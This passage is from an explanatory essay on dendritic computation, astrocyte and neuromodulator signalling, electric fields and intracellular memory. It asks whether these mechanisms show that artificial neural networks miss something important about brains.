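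NMDA receptors have the opposite effect and make neighbouring inputs help each other. The magnesium that plugs their pores at the resting voltage matters for learning, but it also affects how signals combine. Modellers commonly use an equation from Jahr and Stevens (1990) for the share of receptors that are free of the plug:

share unblocked = 1 / (1 + [Mg]·e^(−γV) / 3.57)

V is the local voltage in millivolts, [Mg] is the magnesium concentration outside the cell (about 1 millimolar), and γ sets how steeply the share rises with voltage. With a commonly used γ of 0.062, 4 percent of the receptors are unblocked at −70 millivolts, 23 percent at −40 and 51 percent at −20. NMDA receptors therefore add little current to the first few inputs on a branch. But those inputs raise the local voltage, which unblocks more receptors wherever glutamate has bound, and the extra current raises the voltage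 again. With enough inputs, this feedback produces a local NMDA spike.

An NMDA spike in a thin branch weakens considerably before it reaches the rest of the cell, so branches can operate semi-independently. Polsky, Mel and Schiller tested this in slices of rat cortex in 2004. Inputs to one branch combined in a strongly nonlinear way, while inputs to different branches simply added up. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, can also produce larger calcium spikes. According to *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, these spread more widely through the apical tuft, the branches at the top of the cell's main upward dendrite.

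In 2003 Poirazi, Brannon and Mel proposed a simple formula for all this. They stimulated dozens of synapses on a multi-compartment model of a hippocampal pyramidal cell, in many arrangements, and found that they could predict its firing rate by treating the cell as a small network with two layers:

firing rate = g(a₁·s(input to branch 1) + a₂·s(input to branch 2) + …)

Each branch adds its own inputs and applies an S-shaped function s. The cell body then adds the results, with a weight a for each branch, and applies a final function g. If one active input gives a branch an output of 0.1 and two give it 1, then A and B on the same branch deliver 1 to the cell body, while A and C on different branches deliver only 0.2. A cell with a threshold of 0.5 would respond to "A and B, or C and D", which a point neuron also cannot do. The position of a synapse therefore affects what the cell computes.

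### A dendrite that computes "one or the other, but not both"

The best-known example of a computation inside a dendrite comes from *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used fine electrodes and a laser imaging technique to study dendrites in slices of human brain tissue, and found a previously unknown type of spike (Neuroscience News, *Newly identified dendritic action potentials give humans unique brain power*). These spikes still occurred when the researchers kept sodium out of the dendrites, but stopped when they blocked calcium (Medical Xpress, 2020).

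Unlike ordinary spikes, these calcium spikes were largest when the input only just reached threshold, and shrank as the input grew stronger. A branch with this property can compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. The table gives the XOR for each combination of inputs A and B, and the condition a point neuron with weights w_A and w_B and threshold θ would have to meet to produce it.

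| A | B | XOR | Condition for a point neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w_A ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w_B ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w_A + w_B < θ |

The threshold θ has to be positive, and each weight has to be at least θ, so the two weights together come to at least 2θ, which contradicts the last row. No choice of weights therefore works for a neuron that adds its inputs and fires when the sum reaches a threshold. But a cell can compute XOR if one active input produces a calcium spike of size 1, two produce a spike of size 0.3, and the cell responds to anything above 0.5.

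Gidon and colleagues demonstrated XOR in a computer model based on their recordings, and nobody has yet observed a human neuron using it to solve a problem. Matthew Larkum, who led the work, told ECN Berlin that researchers do not know how these dendrites behave when the whole brain is active. Almost nothing was known about such dendrites in species other than humans and rodents, so the spikes may not be unique to humans.

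Machines can also compute XOR easily. If S is the number of active inputs, and f is the common function that turns negative numbers into zero, a network of ordinary units can calculate f(S) − 2·f(S − 1), which is 0 for no active inputs, 1 for one and 0 for two. A single unit can do the same if a programmer replaces f with a function that rises and then falls, such as S·(2 − S). The human dendrite shows that a point neuron can be a poor model of a cell, but a programmer can add the missing operation with one line of code.

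### Copying a neuron with a deep network

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) measured how large a network of artificial units has to be to do what one neuron does. Their paper is also the first chapter of Beniaguev's thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). The researchers simulated more than 200 hours of activity in a detailed multi-compartment model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, sending random spikes to synapses all over its dendrites. Then they trained artificial networks to predict, from the incoming spikes alone, whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

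The team scored the networks with a measure called the AUC instead of the percentage of correct predictions. A cell that fires once a second is silent in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a network that always predicted silence would be right 99.9 percent of the time. The AUC is the chance that the network rates a spike as more likely in a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than in a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows networks that copied three simulated cells well. A hidden layer is a layer of units between the input and the output.

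| Simulated cell | Copying network | Input history used | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky-bucket point neuron | One hidden unit | 80 ms | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 43 ms | 0.991 |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA receptors | Seven hidden layers, each 128 units wide | 153 ms | 0.991 |

The team trained 137 networks of various sizes on the two versions of the layer 5 cell and set a pass mark of 0.991. With NMDA receptors in the cell, only networks with five to eight layers passed. Without them, much smaller networks passed, even after the team adjusted the input so that the cell fired as often as before. Beniaguev said in Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* that he had expected to need only three or four layers. Most of the successful networks had about 1,000 units.

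Beniaguev and his co-authors also found that four hidden units were enough to copy a single branch of a mouse neuron with nine synapses. One of these units responded most when the synapses became active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. The branch was therefore sensitive to the direction of a sequence, unlike a weight in an ordinary unit.

Beniaguev and his co-authors treat the number of layers as an upper bound, because a smaller network that their training failed to find might also work. London told Quanta Magazine that the relationship between layers and complexity is not obvious, and that needing 1,000 units does not make a neuron exactly 1,000 times as complex. A single very wide layer might be enough, although it would probably need far more data and training.

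### Human cells and rat cells

The same group later compared species. The preprint by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, describes detailed models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells. The final paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. Instead of looking for the smallest network that could copy each cell, the team gave every cell the same three-layer network and measured how badly the network did. The result is the functional complexity index (FCI):

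FCI = log₁₀(1000·(1 − AUC)) / 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1. The human cells averaged 0.3803 and the rat cells 0.2244. The team published the values for individual cells on Hugging Face as *FCI neuron TCNs*. The lowest human value, 0.3146, is higher than the highest rat value, 0.2510.

The index is logarithmic, so the size of the gap is hard to judge from it. The averages correspond to an AUC of about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells. The network therefore fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much for the human cells, but it copied both very well. A three-layer network would have passed the 2021 mark of 0.991 for all 24 cells. The studies are not directly comparable, because the cells in the later one had passive dendrites and received different inputs, but they still give a good reason not to describe a neuron as equivalent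 to a fixed number of layers.

Aizenbud and colleagues traced the difference to the shape of the dendrites and the properties of the synapses. When they gave all the cells rat synapses, the gap between species narrowed but did not disappear. Of 58 measurements of shape, the total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor and accounted for 74 percent of the variation in the index. Adding the length of the longest branch between two forks raised this to 81 percent. The number of such branches alone accounted for 29 percent. The preprint also reports that 23 measurements account for all the variation, but this means little, because a linear formula with 23 measurements and a constant can fit almost any 24 numbers exactly.

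Human synapses raised the index because they let in more current and their NMDA receptors responded more steeply to voltage. Either change alone raised it only slightly. In a simulated human branch with both, inputs began to reinforce one another at about 35 active synapses. In the equation for the magnesium plug, γ sets the steepness. Between −70 and −20 millivolts, the unblocked share of receptors rises about 11-fold with a γ of 0.062 and about 32-fold with an illustrative γ of 0.08.

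Human neurons may be harder for a network to copy than rodent neurons partly because the network has more inputs to learn. Aizenbud and colleagues placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives an average total dendrite length of 11.6 millimetres for human cells in layers 2 and 3, compared with 5.5 in rodents. At that density, cells of those lengths would have about 11,600 and 5,500 excitatory synapses.

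The ranking seems robust. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that a representative human cell was harder to copy than a rat cell at every network depth the researchers tried. But the passive dendrites in these models could not produce the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues found, so the index might change once modellers have enough data to include those spikes.

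The evidence does not support the larger claims that have accompanied the study. Steigman's press release says human neurons perform more complex computations than those of "other mammals", and Dolan (2026) repeats the comparison in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, but the study modeled only human and rat neurons. Human and rodent dendrites also seem to follow similar rules. Yoon (2024) found in *Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons* that the point at which inputs stop adding up linearly depends on a synapse's distance from the main upward dendrite, and that rodent cells behave analogously. Human dendrites may also affect intelligence through the wiring between cells. In computer reconstructions in *Of mice and men*, the shape of human dendrites led to more complex networks.

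### Dendrites and learning

Dendrites might matter more for how a brain learns than for what each cell does in a given millisecond. The clearest evidence is behavioural timescale plasticity, which Bittner, Magee and colleagues described in 2017 in mouse place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular place. Calcium channels in a place cell's dendrites can hold its voltage high for an unusually long time, which is called a plateau potential. Synapses that were active within a few seconds before or after the plateau can then grow stronger, even if they did nothing to cause it. A single plateau can be enough to make a cell fire at a new place.

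If a mouse runs at 20 centimetres per second, an input two seconds before the plateau arrived when the mouse was 40 centimetres further back along the track. On the next lap, the cell can start to fire before the mouse reaches the place where the plateau occurred. The classical millisecond rules cannot explain this. A modeller can approximate the effect by giving each synapse a slowly fading trace of its recent activity and changing the synapse's weight when a plateau occurs. If the trace fades with a time constant of two seconds, an input two seconds before the plateau has 37 percent of its original influence, and one six seconds before has 5 percent.

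Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, make the stronger claim that brains need dendritic compartments for powerful learning. They concede that the resemblance between a neuron and a deep network does not show this. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because deep networks already perform the same computations with point neurons. Their argument is about how a synapse receives the signal to change.

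Backpropagation works by sending errors back through the network after the activity has gone forward. A biological synapse passes signals mainly in one direction and can react only to what is happening near it. Chemicals that signal reward or surprise can reach it, but they spread slowly and affect many cells at once. Von Hünerbein and colleagues argue that a neuron with separate compartments can hold a prediction and a target at the same time, so that each synapse has an error signal of its own. The simplest model they review, by Urbanczik and Senn, uses this rule:

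Δw = η·(actual rate − predicted rate)·r

Δw is the change in a synaptic weight, η is the learning rate and r is the firing rate of the sending cell. The actual rate is the cell body's firing rate, and the predicted rate is the rate the dendrite alone would produce. Suppose a teaching signal makes the cell body fire 8 times a second when the predicted rate is 5. The difference is positive, so active synapses on the dendrite grow stronger. Once the predicted rate reaches 8, the difference is zero and learning stops. A synapse from a silent cell does not change, because r is zero.

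The components of this rule have some biological support. Von Hünerbein and colleagues cite recordings from freely moving animals in which dendrites spiked several times as often as cell bodies, and evidence that inhibition near the cell body can suppress its firing while leaving the dendrites largely unaffected. So the two compartments can carry different signals, but this does not show that the brain uses the difference to correct errors. It is also hard to establish that one cell has to hold both signals in separate compartments, because some models compute errors in separate neurons.

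Computers don't need dendrites for this kind of learning, even if brains do. A program can read any weight in memory and send an error anywhere else, which is why backpropagation works on ordinary hardware. The argument applies better to chips that imitate neurons and keep memory and calculation together. Von Hünerbein and colleagues think local learning could greatly reduce the energy that AI systems use, because much of that energy goes into moving information between components.

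### What this implies for machines

The cells in the copying studies were computer simulations, as Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, pointed out to Quanta Magazine. The magazine adds that nobody can yet record all of a real neuron's inputs and outputs. Real cells could be more complex than the models. The studies also could not have revealed a non-computational ingredient, because the behaviour they copied came from a program. They do show that ordinary artificial units can reproduce the combined effect of many known mechanisms. Beniaguev's copy of the layer 5 cell ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation, and it also worked on clustered and synchronized inputs that were absent from its training.

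A cell that is hard to imitate is not necessarily doing anything useful. Programs that scramble passwords are designed to be unpredictable and would be extremely hard for a network to copy, but nobody would call them intelligent. The simulated neurons received random input and had no task to perform. The press release cites telling cats from dogs as an example of what such cells can do, but neither study's comparison tested this. As a better test, Beniaguev and his co-authors suggest training the copy of a neuron on a task such as reading handwritten digits, then checking whether the original cell model could do it with its synapses arranged accordingly.

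The cell is also less flexible than its copy. Training can change the weights in every layer of an ordinary deep network, but learning in a neuron mainly changes the synapses, which correspond to the copy's first layer. The later layers represent fixed properties of the cell. Beniaguev and his co-authors note that individual branches can also change their excitability, but a neuron still cannot adjust as freely as 1,000 separately trainable units.

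The copies may also include detail that the brain does not use. They had to predict spikes to the millisecond, while London's earlier experiments on rats suggested that the cortex relies mostly on how often cells fire. If so, something closer to the two-layer model of Poirazi, Brannon and Mel, which was built to predict firing rates, might be enough for many purposes. Other experiments found evidence for precise timing, which makes this uncertain and is one reason the larger estimates Carlsmith considered remain possible.

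*Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) describes a further puzzle. Networks of point neurons can reproduce many of the activity patterns that neuroscientists see across large groups of cells. If those patterns carry the brain's information, it is unclear why individual cells would need to compute in their dendrites. Neurons need branches anyway to collect thousands of inputs, so some of the dendritic computation could be a by-product of having them.

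But brains have a practical reason to compute in their dendrites. An animal has to fit its neurons into a skull and feed them, so if one cell can do the work of many simple units, it saves space and wiring. Dendrites would then be important to how human brains achieve so much on 20 watts, but a machine that can use more units and more energy wouldn't need them.

Segev has proposed building AI from units that are each a small deep network. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Quanta Magazine it was an open question whether this would give any computational advantage. To settle it, researchers would have to compare networks of simple units with networks of dendritic units on the same tasks, with the same amount of computation and training data. If the dendritic networks consistently learned things the others could not, the evidence that today's machines are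 missing something important would be much stronger.

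## Signals outside the synapse: glial cells, diffusing chemicals and electric fields

Besides signals at synapses, neurons respond to glial cells, to chemicals that drift through the fluid around them, and to the electric fields of their neighbours. Even models with detailed dendrites usually assume that neurons influence one another only through synapses. A connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses, also leaves out these other influences. Marc Freeman, a neuroscientist at Oregon Health and Science University, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that firing patterns can change dramatically while the connections stay the same, so the connections alone cannot explain how the brain works.

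Critics often call the view they oppose the "neuron doctrine". The phrase originally meant that the nervous system consists of separate cells, which few people now dispute. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the stronger view that spikes alone are enough to explain cognition and consciousness.

### How astrocytes act on synapses

The brain has about as many glial cells as neurons. Perhaps 20 to 40 percent of glial cells are astrocytes, star-shaped cells with fine branches that wrap around synapses. According to *Astrocytes, Noradrenaline, α1-Adrenoreceptors, and Neuromodulation*, up to 90 percent of synapses in the mouse cortex have an astrocyte branch beside them. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a single human astrocyte may touch two million synapses.

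Astrocytes signal with calcium rather than spikes. When a transmitter binds to an astrocyte's receptors, it can start a chain of reactions that releases calcium from stores inside the cell. As *Characterization of the Astrocyte Calcium Response to Norepinephrine* describes, the astrocyte may then release its own signalling molecules, change how fast it clears transmitter from the synapse, or alter the concentration of ions around the neurons.

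Neuroscientists argued for years about whether this matters in a normal brain. *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes*, a 2014 review, cites experiments on slices of mouse hippocampus in which researchers either raised astrocyte calcium artificially or reduced it genetically. Neither change had a notable effect on excitatory synapses.

Three papers in *Science* in May 2025 made a much stronger case. All three concern noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine) or its equivalent in flies. Small clusters of neurons in the brainstem release noradrenaline across much of the brain when an animal is alert or surprised. Researchers had long assumed that it acts directly on neurons.

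*Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of one of these papers, tested that assumption in slices of mouse hippocampus. Noradrenaline weakened the synapses by about 23 percent, because each spike became less likely to release transmitter. When the team deleted the noradrenaline receptor from neurons, the synapses weakened just as before. When they deleted it from astrocytes instead, noradrenaline had no effect.

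Noradrenaline raises calcium in the astrocyte, which triggers the release of ATP, the molecule that also carries energy in cells. Enzymes outside the cell turn the ATP into adenosine, which binds to the ends of nearby axons and makes them release less transmitter. The effect disappeared when the team destroyed the adenosine, blocked its receptor or used mice without one of the enzymes that produce it. When they reduced the calcium response by about 75 percent, roughly a fifth of the effect remained. Lefton and colleagues acknowledge that noradrenaline might also act directly on neurons to some extent, but they attribute the remaining effect to the remaining calcium, and the deletion experiments fit this explanation better.

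This signal is broad and much slower than an ordinary synapse, which acts within milliseconds. When light made axons in the slice release their own noradrenaline, the synapses weakened within 20 seconds and recovered within two minutes after the light went off. Calcium also rose throughout nearly every astrocyte in view, so the signal probably reached a very large number of synapses at once.

Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, showed that such a signal can change a living animal's behavior. Young zebrafish swim to keep their position when the scene around them drifts. The researchers held fish in gel with their tails free and projected a moving pattern below them. Normally, each tail stroke shifted the pattern as if the fish had moved. When the researchers switched off this feedback, the fish struggled harder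 at first, then stopped swimming for tens of seconds.

Noradrenaline neurons drove both struggling and stopping, but only stopping depended on astroglia, a group of cells that includes astrocytes and their fish equivalents. A drug that prevents noradrenaline from raising calcium in these cells reduced stopping but left struggling intact. Extra ATP made fish stop sooner, while caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, made them less likely to stop. In the fish, adenosine acts through a different receptor than in the mouse slices, and it excites neurons that suppress swimming. The chain of chemicals is similar in both animals, but its effect depends on which neurons receive the adenosine.

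The fly paper, *GPCR signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity* (Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), describes how one chemical can control an astrocyte's response to others. According to BioSource Software's company blog, tyramine, a fly counterpart of noradrenaline, causes astrocytes to move dopamine receptors to their surface. The same amount of dopamine then has a larger effect than before. Misha Ahrens, who led the fish study, told The Transmitter (*Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior*) that finding related signals in flies, fish and mice suggests that evolution has conserved the pathway.

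Astrocytes also take part in memory recall. In 2024 Benjamin Deneen's group at Baylor College of Medicine found that when mice learned to fear a place, some astrocytes in the hippocampus switched on a gene that neurons also switch on after strong activity. Activating those astrocytes later made the mice freeze in a different place, and removing one protein from them impaired recall. In 2025 Jun Nagai's group at RIKEN reported that, after a frightening experience, some astrocytes gradually produce more receptors for noradrenaline. They then respond more strongly when the mouse recalls the experience, which helps stabilize the memory.

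None of this shows that astrocytes store the memory itself. The astrocytes that Deneen's group activated lie close to the neurons that were active during learning, so activating them may have triggered a memory stored in those neurons. Astrocytes also supply neurons with lactate, a fuel, while memories form, according to *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior*. Some memory failures after interference with astrocytes could therefore occur because neurons lack fuel.

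### A model of memory inside astrocytes

Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023), in *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory*, propose that astrocytes store memories. Their work is a mathematical theory tested in computer simulations. It concerns associative memory, which recovers a whole pattern from part of it, as when a few notes bring back a song.

The classic model is the Hopfield network, in which each memory is a pattern of active and inactive neurons. The synaptic weights pull the network from a partial or damaged pattern towards the most similar stored one. Memories interfere with each other if the network stores more than about 0.14 per neuron, or 140 for a network of 1,000 neurons, according to Krotov and Hopfield's *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020).

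In the astrocyte model, calcium moves between the branches of a single astrocyte, so activity at one synapse can change the strength of another. Once the calcium and the synapses have settled, the input to neuron i is:

input to i = sum of T_ijkl·φj·φk·φl over all j, k and l

Each φ is a neuron's firing rate. T_ijkl describes how strongly calcium links the branch at the synapse between neurons i and j to the branch at the synapse between k and l. In a Hopfield network, each term contains only one firing rate.

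Multiplying three rates strengthens the pull of the correct memory relative to the others. Suppose we score how closely a network of 100 neurons matches each stored pattern. A perfect match scores 100, while an unrelated pattern typically scores about 10 by chance. In a Hopfield network, each pattern's pull is proportional to its score, so the correct memory pulls 10 times as hard as an unrelated one. In the astrocyte model, the pull is proportional to the cube of the score, so the correct memory pulls about 1,000 times as hard. The network can therefore store many more patterns before their combined pull overwhelms that of the correct one.

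The number of memories the model stores can grow as N³, where N is the number of neurons. Because the model has about N² synapses and N² astrocyte branches, the number of memories per component grows in proportion to N. This ratio stays constant in the earlier biological version that Kozachkov and colleagues use for comparison.

This advantage depends on what we count as a component. To reach full capacity, every branch of the astrocyte must have a separate adjustable link to every other branch. For 1,000 neurons, that means about a trillion links. The network could then store roughly a billion memories of 1,000 bits each, or about one bit per link. By the same estimate, a Hopfield network stores about one bit per synaptic weight, so the astrocyte's extra capacity comes from having far more links, not from storing more in each one. If real branches have only a few links each, most of that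 extra capacity disappears. Kozachkov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether an astrocyte can support such detailed communication.

In one simulation, the researchers stored 25 small photographs in the model and showed it retrieving four. A less idealized version filled in pictures with about 40 percent of their pixels missing. The model's main biological prediction, that preventing calcium from spreading inside astrocytes will impair recall, is still untested. Large capacity also does not require astrocytes. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes a network whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons, which do not directly represent the stored pattern.

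The model also suggests that machines may already have a version of what astrocytes do. If every T_ijkl is 1, the network approximates self-attention, the operation in current language models that lets each word's representation draw on the other words in a text.

### Chemicals that change what a circuit does

Noradrenaline is a neuromodulator, a chemical that changes how neurons respond instead of passing on a particular spike. Others include dopamine, serotonin and many neuropeptides (short chains of amino acids), such as oxytocin. Most bind to receptors that start reactions inside a cell. Those reactions can make the cell easier or harder to excite, or change the strength of its synapses, for seconds or minutes.

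A small change of this kind can alter what a circuit computes. A McCulloch-Pitts unit with a threshold of 1 and two inputs that each contribute 0.6 computes "A and B", because it needs both inputs to reach the threshold. If a modulator doubles the effect of each input, one input is enough, and the unit computes "A or B" with the same wiring.

The clearest biological examples come from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small crustacean circuit that Eve Marder studies, where different modulators make the same cells produce different rhythms. In 1991 Meyrand, Simmers and Moulins found an extreme case in the lobster. When a pair of modulatory neurons fired, cells from several separate circuits stopped producing their usual rhythms and together produced a new one, apparently for swallowing. Marder told Carlsmith that most models of the ganglion don't reproduce the smooth transitions between rhythms.

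Neurons release neuropeptides slowly, and the peptides take a long time to reach their targets. According to Leng and Ludwig, whom Carlsmith cites, a nerve ending may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of peptide. The molecules can then drift for hundreds of micrometres. Diffusion time grows with the square of distance, so travelling 200 micrometres takes about 100 million times as long as crossing a 20-nanometre synaptic gap. Leng and Ludwig call peptides "public announcements" from one population of neurons to another.

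Only cells with the right receptor respond to a given peptide, so the signal can be specific even though it spreads widely. Smith and colleagues inferred in 2019 from patterns of gene activity that the cortex contains dozens of distinct peptide networks, which together link all its neurons. Gene activity shows which cells could exchange these signals but not how often they do. A more direct test is possible in the worm *C. elegans*, because researchers have mapped both its synapses and its likely peptide connections.

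### Electric fields

When current enters one part of a neuron and leaves another, it returns through the fluid outside. This creates small voltage differences in the fluid, and the resulting electric field slightly shifts the voltage across the membranes of nearby cells. When a field influences other neurons this way, without synapses, the effect is called ephaptic coupling. A single cell's field is tiny, but the fields of thousands of cells can add up when the cells are active together.

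In 2011, Anastassiou and colleagues measured how electric fields affect neurons in slices of rat cortex. As Carlsmith reports, the fields changed the voltage at the cell body by less than 0.5 millivolts, about a thirtieth of the gap between the resting voltage and the firing threshold. They could still strongly influence when cells fired, especially if the field changed slowly.

The leaky-bucket model helps explain how such a small shift can matter. With a threshold 15 millivolts above rest, a time constant of 20 milliseconds and an input that would lift the voltage by 20 millivolts, the voltage rises by only about 0.25 millivolts per millisecond as it nears threshold. An extra 0.5 millivolts then makes the spike come about 2 milliseconds earlier. The field therefore mainly changes the timing of spikes that other inputs would have caused anyway.

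Chiang and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2019. They cut hippocampal tissue in two, leaving no synapse or other contact between the pieces, and a slow wave of activity still passed from one to the other. The wave stopped when they applied an electric field that cancelled the tissue's own. Waves of this type travel at only about 0.1 metres per second, some 200 times slower than a spike in the squid's giant axon. A field spreads almost instantly, but each group of cells has to become active before its field can excite the next.

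These experiments show that fields can affect neurons in slices, but not that a healthy brain relies on them. In 2015, Anastassiou and Koch described whether it does as the biggest open question about the effect. In a living brain, hundreds of synaptic inputs constantly disturb each cell. London and colleagues estimated the unexplained variation in a neuron's voltage at 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, which is at least four times as large as the effect of the field. A field might still matter because it pushes many cells in the same direction. If the noise in each cell is independent, averaging over 10,000 cells makes it 100 times smaller, and a shared shift of half a millivolt would be obvious in the average.

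Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller have proposed a much larger role for electric fields. Miller's laboratory found that the neurons holding a particular item in memory vary from trial to trial. According to Campero and colleagues, this led Miller to argue that working memory gets its stability from electric fields. In 2023 Pinotsis and Miller estimated the fields in the brain using recordings from animals that were remembering a location. They concluded that the fields guide the neurons and link the brain areas that take part in a memory.

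The stability of a field is weak evidence that it controls anything. If 500 of 1,000 neurons are active on every trial, but a different 500 each time, the total stays the same even if it influences none of them. Pinotsis and Miller used statistical models to test whether the field influences the neurons, but they did not change the field itself. Chiang and colleagues did cancel a field in tissue, and a stronger test would be to do the same in an animal during a memory task and see whether the animal forgets.

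### The field as the seat of consciousness

Johnjoe McFadden, a geneticist at the University of Surrey, goes further and argues that consciousness is located in the brain's electromagnetic field. He starts from the binding problem, which is how we experience a red ball as a single object when neurons in different places process its colour, shape and position. The fields of these separate neurons combine into one, and McFadden concludes that this combined field unites the experience. He predicts that AI on conventional computers will never be conscious.

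Supporters of field theories cite a study in which neurons that process a visual stimulus fired together when an animal attended to it and out of step when it did not. Synchronous firing produces a stronger field, as these theories require. But inputs that arrive together also have a greater effect through synapses, because they add up before they fade. The finding therefore does not show whether the field or the synapses matter.

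McFadden's solution to the binding problem is also incomplete. The electromagnetic field does not end at the skull, so the theory has to explain why one person's experience does not merge with someone else's. Some supporters look for boundaries in the field's topology, meaning features of its shape that survive stretching and bending. Even if they find them, they still need a reason to think that a physically unified field is conscious.

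Physicists know the equations for electric fields, so a program could calculate how ephaptic coupling changes each neuron's firing. Models that omit this mechanism could therefore add it. McFadden would deny that the resulting program was conscious, because the numbers in its memory are not a field. He is proposing a non-computational ingredient, though not necessarily a biological one, since a machine with the right physical field might also be conscious.

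### How well the defenders' replies work

Defenders of the standard picture usually accept that these signals exist. They argue that the signals are slow, are weak or carry little information, or that modellers can add them as extra variables.

Neuropeptides and most astrocyte signals are slow, but electric fields are not, and in one experiment that Carlsmith cites, some astrocytes responded about 120 milliseconds after neurons fired. A slow signal is unlikely to carry the details of a face that someone recognizes in a fraction of a second, but it can set the state of the circuit in advance and control longer-lasting behaviour, such as the fish's decision to stop swimming. Marder also warned Carlsmith that neuroscientists separate fast and slow processes partly because their experiments and computers are limited, even though the two interact in the brain.

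The claim that the signals are weak applies mainly to electric fields. Anthony Zador told Carlsmith he thought these fields were very unlikely to matter to the brain's information processing. Noradrenaline clearly matters, since it stops a fish from swimming.

Many of these signals probably carry little information. Suppose the noradrenaline level in a region can take 16 distinguishable values and changes once a second. That is 4 bits per second for the whole region, whereas Carlsmith estimates that a single neuron might receive 10,000 bits per second or more through its synapses. But a model that leaves out the noradrenaline signal may compute the wrong function, such as "and" where the brain computes "or".

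Astrocytes are harder to judge. If Kozachkov and colleagues are right, astrocytes hold an enormous amount of information. Zador doubts that glia are important to computing, and Carlsmith notes that, by one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. This low energy use is a reason to doubt that glia do most of the brain's rapid signalling, but it is weaker evidence against a role in memory, because storing information need not take much energy.

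A program could in principle include all the measured effects. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, told Carlsmith that glia would about double the computation required. Fields could take more computation than that, because a program might have to divide the space around the neurons into small blocks and calculate the field in each. The modeller would also need to know which receptors each cell has and how it responds to them, which a connectome does not show. Alex Chen, who led the fish study, told the Janelia institute, where he did part of the work, that researchers have to combine such biochemical information with the wiring to understand what the brain is doing. The critics are right that a wiring diagram is not enough, but that is no reason to think a machine could not do the same things.

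Objections to the neuron doctrine differ in what they imply about machine consciousness. Campero and colleagues point out that an objection may only be a claim about which algorithm a conscious system has to run, in which case a better program could overcome it. Other versions hold that the brain's chemistry itself matters, or, as in biological computationalism, that its mixture of spikes and continuous fields is a kind of computation that digital machines cannot perform. Neuromodulators affect consciousness in people, since they help control sleep and waking. As far as anyone has shown, they do this by changing the activity of neurons, so we cannot infer from their effects whether the same activity in another material would also be conscious.

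## The view that memory is stored inside cells

On the standard account, the brain stores memories by changing the strength of synapses. C. R. Gallistel, a psychologist at Rutgers University, thinks neuroscientists have been looking for memory in the wrong place for more than a century. In *The physical basis of memory* (Gallistel, 2021), he argues that neurons store what an animal learns in molecules inside the cell, much as DNA stores inherited information. If he is right, a connectome, which maps the connections between neurons, leaves out most of what a brain remembers, and any model that learns only by changing synaptic weights leaves out the mechanism that stores it.

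Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. Richard Semon introduced the term in the early 20th century for the lasting changes that an experience leaves in a group of neurons (Josselyn and Tonegawa, *Memory engrams*, 2020).

### Numbers in an insect's brain

Gallistel's argument starts from the fact that animals remember quantities. Desert ants search for food along winding routes, on trips that can last more than an hour and cover more than 1,200 metres, and then head for home. They do this by dead reckoning, which means adding up every movement to keep track of their position. An ant counts its steps and uses the sun as a compass. With each step of length s in the compass direction θ, its position changes by:

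change to the east = s·sin θ

change to the north = s·cos θ

If an ant's changes in position add up to 30 metres east and 40 metres north, the nest is 30 metres west and 40 metres south of it. The ant must then travel √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres to the south-west. When it finds food, it also stores the food's position for its next trip.

Bees seem to do arithmetic with two stored positions. Foragers learn the location of a new food source from the dances of other bees. In an experiment that Gallistel describes in *The Coding Question* (2017), bees that found no nectar at their usual source sometimes flew directly from there to the one they had learned about from dances. If the usual source is 200 metres east and 300 north of the hive, and the new one is 500 east and 100 north, the bee has to subtract the first position from the second to work out that it should fly 300 metres east and 200 south.

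The second step is that later calculations must be able to read the stored number. A parent who wonders whether there is time for an errand before collecting the children combines driving times, queues and distances learned on different days. The parent couldn't have known when learning them which calculation they would be used in. Gallistel thinks an association between two things is not enough for this. A link between the hive and a flower patch might make a bee think of one when it thinks of the other, but it doesn't give the distance between them.

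### Why a synaptic weight is hard to read

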